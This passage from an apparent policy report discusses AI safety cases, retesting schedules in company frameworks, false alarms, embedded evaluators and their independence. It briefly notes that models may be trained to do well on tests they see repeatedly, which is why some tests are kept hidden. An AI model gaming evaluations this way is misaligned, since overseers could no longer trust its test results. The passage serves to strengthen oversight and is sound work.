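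A safety case also applies only to one system at one time. An argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm (an inability argument) can fail as soon as someone connects the model to better tools, so its author needs to state what would make it invalid.

### Continuous reassessment

Companies could repeat tests whenever something important changes, not just once a year. In the 2025 frameworks, Naver called for a new evaluation every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold, and Anthropic used both fixed intervals and increases in computing power to decide when to retest. Seven of the twelve companies made little or no commitment to a schedule. AIUC-1 certification, which covers AI agents, includes quarterly retests.

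Frequent tests keep a report from becoming outdated, but only for the hazards they cover. They also produce false alarms. If a safe model has an independent 5% chance of failing each monthly test, it has a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year. Managers who investigate several false alarms may start to dismiss real ones. A stricter threshold for raising the alarm would reduce the number of false alarms, but it would also miss some genuine problems.

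Developers may train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on tests they see every month, so evaluators would need to keep some tests hidden from them. Someone outside the product team also needs the authority to delay a release when a result is bad. Otherwise, the company could record problems more often and still release the model.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator based at the laboratory could examine models before release, watch staff run the tests and see how the company uses its models internally. This would help with hazards that nobody has listed, because the evaluator could ask about a strange result as soon as it appeared, while an annual auditor might never learn of it.

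The main danger is that evaluators come to think like the people they work beside, or hope to work for them. Rotating evaluators and having a public body pay them would reduce this risk, as random assignment and central payment may have done in Gujarat. Companies would have good reason to worry about leaks, so they would probably want strict confidentiality, which could prevent evaluators from warning outsiders.

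All twelve companies in the SaferAI study scored 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings independently and without suppression. Better access has limited use if the developer can suppress what the evaluator finds. A state could address this without settling the technical questions by giving evaluators the right to send an unedited report to a regulator and to state publicly whether the company restricted their work.
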